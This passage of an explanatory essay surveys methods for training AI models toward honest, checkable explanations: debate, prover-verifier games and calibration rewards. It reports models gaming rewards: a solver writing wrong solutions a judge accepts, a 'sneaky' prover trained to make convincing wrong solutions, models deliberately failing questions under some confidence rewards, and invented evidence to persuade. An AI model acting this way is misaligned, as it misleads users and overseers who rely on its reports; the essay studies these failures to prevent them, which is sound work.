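A model can earn a reward for readers' accuracy without arguing honestly. If it can tell that the water is clean, it earns the most by making the resident as sure of this as possible, and an invented laboratory test might do that better than a real but complicated one. The resident would then hold a true belief for a bad reason. Preventing this would require a support reward as well, and Band and colleagues did not test the two together.

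### Explaining both the claim and its denial

The resident could check a model's explanation by asking for a counter-explanation, and researchers could turn the same check into a score. They would have a model explain a claim to some readers and its denial to others, and reward the model only if the true side persuaded readers more often than the false side.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran essentially this test on 68 people in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. GPT-4o argued for or against factual claims about COVID-19, and people could question it over three rounds. A random half of its assigned positions were false. In other sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated each other. All the advocates received relevant sources to cite. The table, calculated from the published figures, shows how often people sided with a true or a false position.

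| | Sided with a true position | Sided with a false position | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing one adviser | 62% | 39% | 1.6 |
| After hearing one adviser | 84% | 63% | 1.3 |
| Before a debate | 63% | 37% | 1.7 |
| After a debate | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |

A single adviser was persuasive when arguing either side, so people's approval became weaker evidence that a position was true. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%, because their rejections became stronger evidence that a position was false. After a debate, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and people's confidence was better calibrated than after hearing one adviser.

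The comparison with a single adviser is harsher than everyday chatbot use, because the adviser was wrong about half the time. If people had responded the same way to an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have done better than they did after the debates. However, a training reward has to work when the model is wrong.

A model could cheat on this test by arguing badly for whichever side it expects to be false. Its explanations would then seem to distinguish true answers from false ones, even though it could have made a strong case for either side. Some positions are also easier to defend than others, whether or not they are true. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) deals with this in debates by having each model argue for both answers and averaging the results.

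Asking readers to rate argument quality would be a poor substitute for measuring their beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs, but that arguing against those beliefs could produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments.

### Debate as a training method

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Each debater earns a reward for winning, so neither gains by arguing badly on purpose. In a debate about the town's water, the debater who denied the solvent claim would have a reason to mention how often managers resign.

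Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise within the debate group was statistically significant. Judging from the percentages, though, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. People who answered a related question after the debate, instead of the one debated, also did somewhat better, but that rise could easily have been chance.

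Neither experiment trained the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics problems. A Gemini model wrote a solution, and the same model in another role criticised it. A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether the solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes that it was right, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

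Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising during training while its accuracy eventually fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy held up for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for right answers.

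In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. People have shown a similar bias, trusting longer explanations more. Kenton and colleagues fixed the problem by penalising criticisms over a limit of up to 150 words, but they acknowledge that this can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They did not test whether the trained model's solutions were easier for people to judge.

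### Training explanations that a weaker checker can verify

Prover-verifier training also has a model argue for right and wrong answers, but the judge sees one argument at a time. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied it to school mathematics. They alternated between two steps:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including the convincing wrong solutions from earlier rounds.
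2. Train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns more for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns more for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

The aim is a verifier that accepts correct solutions and that no prover of the same kind can fool. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover solely to get answers right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate than they had been with the original model's solutions.

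After several rounds of prover-verifier training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, even though the helpful prover was much more accurate. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The same training therefore produced both clearer correct solutions and more deceptive wrong ones, so a developer has to make sure to deploy only the helpful role.

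The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only on correctness, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax. To avoid it, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions to make them easier to check. Early results suggest that this makes solutions clearer without reducing accuracy, but the method has not yet been tested with people.

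School mathematics suits this method because people can check each step, as they can with the LSAT questions but not with a guess about the manager's motive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a person may get even a prescribed check wrong, and that an honest model may not answer a fair question adequately. Guarantees that assume a reliable verifier then no longer apply.

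### Stated confidence that matches accuracy

Many developers train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't penalize a model for guessing, or for sounding certain when it guesses. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), such training can make a model's confidence less accurate even as its answers improve.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence with each answer and changed the reward to:

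reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

If the calibration part of the reward is too strong relative to the other part, a deliberately wrong answer given with almost no confidence can earn more than an honest attempt. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under three versions of the reward. The deliberately wrong answer earns about 0 in each version.

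| Chance that an honest attempt is right | Squared error | Squared error counted twice | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithm, a model earns more reward on average by deliberately failing any question it has less than about a 65% chance of getting right. Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards allow this strategy and found in experiments that models learn to use it on some questions.

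Damani and colleagues found that training with the single squared error gave a calibration error of 0.03 on questions that required combining several documents, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. On other kinds of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46. The experiments used a fairly small model and measured its stated confidence without involving human readers. The benefit for readers is an inference from earlier research, in which people judged answers more accurately when phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal probability.

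A confidence reward on the final answer does not constrain the explanation. A model could correctly put the solvent claim at 9% and then describe how the manager knew and the council hid the results. The method by Zhang and colleagues asks the model for its confidence in each sentence as well. But a reader who sees 50% beside each of the two links might still not realise that the whole story has a probability of only 2.2%.

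Tan and colleagues also describe a scheme in which leaving a question open can score better than guessing. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t), where t is the confidence the model should have before it answers. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the manager resigned because he knew. Asserting that he did has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3, or −1, so the better answer is "nobody has reported why he resigned", which earns 0.

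### When nobody knows the answer

Someone would have to know the manager's motive to apply that reward. Similarly, scoring readers' beliefs requires a known outcome, and prover-verifier training requires right answers. Developers can train a model on questions with known answers and hope that it becomes equally careful elsewhere. Band and colleagues' results on biomedical questions suggest that some, but not all, of the improvement carries over. Quiz questions also rarely ask about hidden motives.

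Debate doesn't need a known answer during training, but it needs a judge. Most of these methods use a language model as the judge, and models may not respond to text as people do. Carro and colleagues found that a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) reports that some models rate debate speeches about as well as human annotators do, though strong models tend to give lower scores than people.

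Models may also weigh evidence differently. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 science questions with different kinds of evidence. Its average confidence was 85% with no evidence and 94% with good evidence. Confidence stayed at about 94% when they added sentences contradicting the good evidence. Evidence from a different question should have left it at 85%, but it fell to 71%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

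A simulated reader can also be too accurate to stand in for readers who are easier to mislead. When Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people, the judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Accurate judges are still useful for deciding which side is right.

*BOW* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about the next word, shows mathematically that if a perfect scorer already has all the information a model used to write a text, the text can't change the scorer's prediction, and so can't affect the reward. A perfectly rational reader who knew the three facts about the town would keep their estimate at 8.7% after reading the solvent story. The story wouldn't lower the model's reward in training, although it could still mislead the resident. Developers would therefore need simulated readers that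 make the same mistakes as people, and would have to keep checking them against people as the model learned to exploit the differences.

A strict support rule has the opposite fault, because it would penalise reasoning that readers need, such as the comparison of dates that linked the wool coat to the woman's rashes. A model rewarded only for claims that have their own source would learn to list the two sets of dates without comparing them. A better rule might allow an inference if the model labels it as one, cites the facts it combines, and states a probability that later evidence can test.
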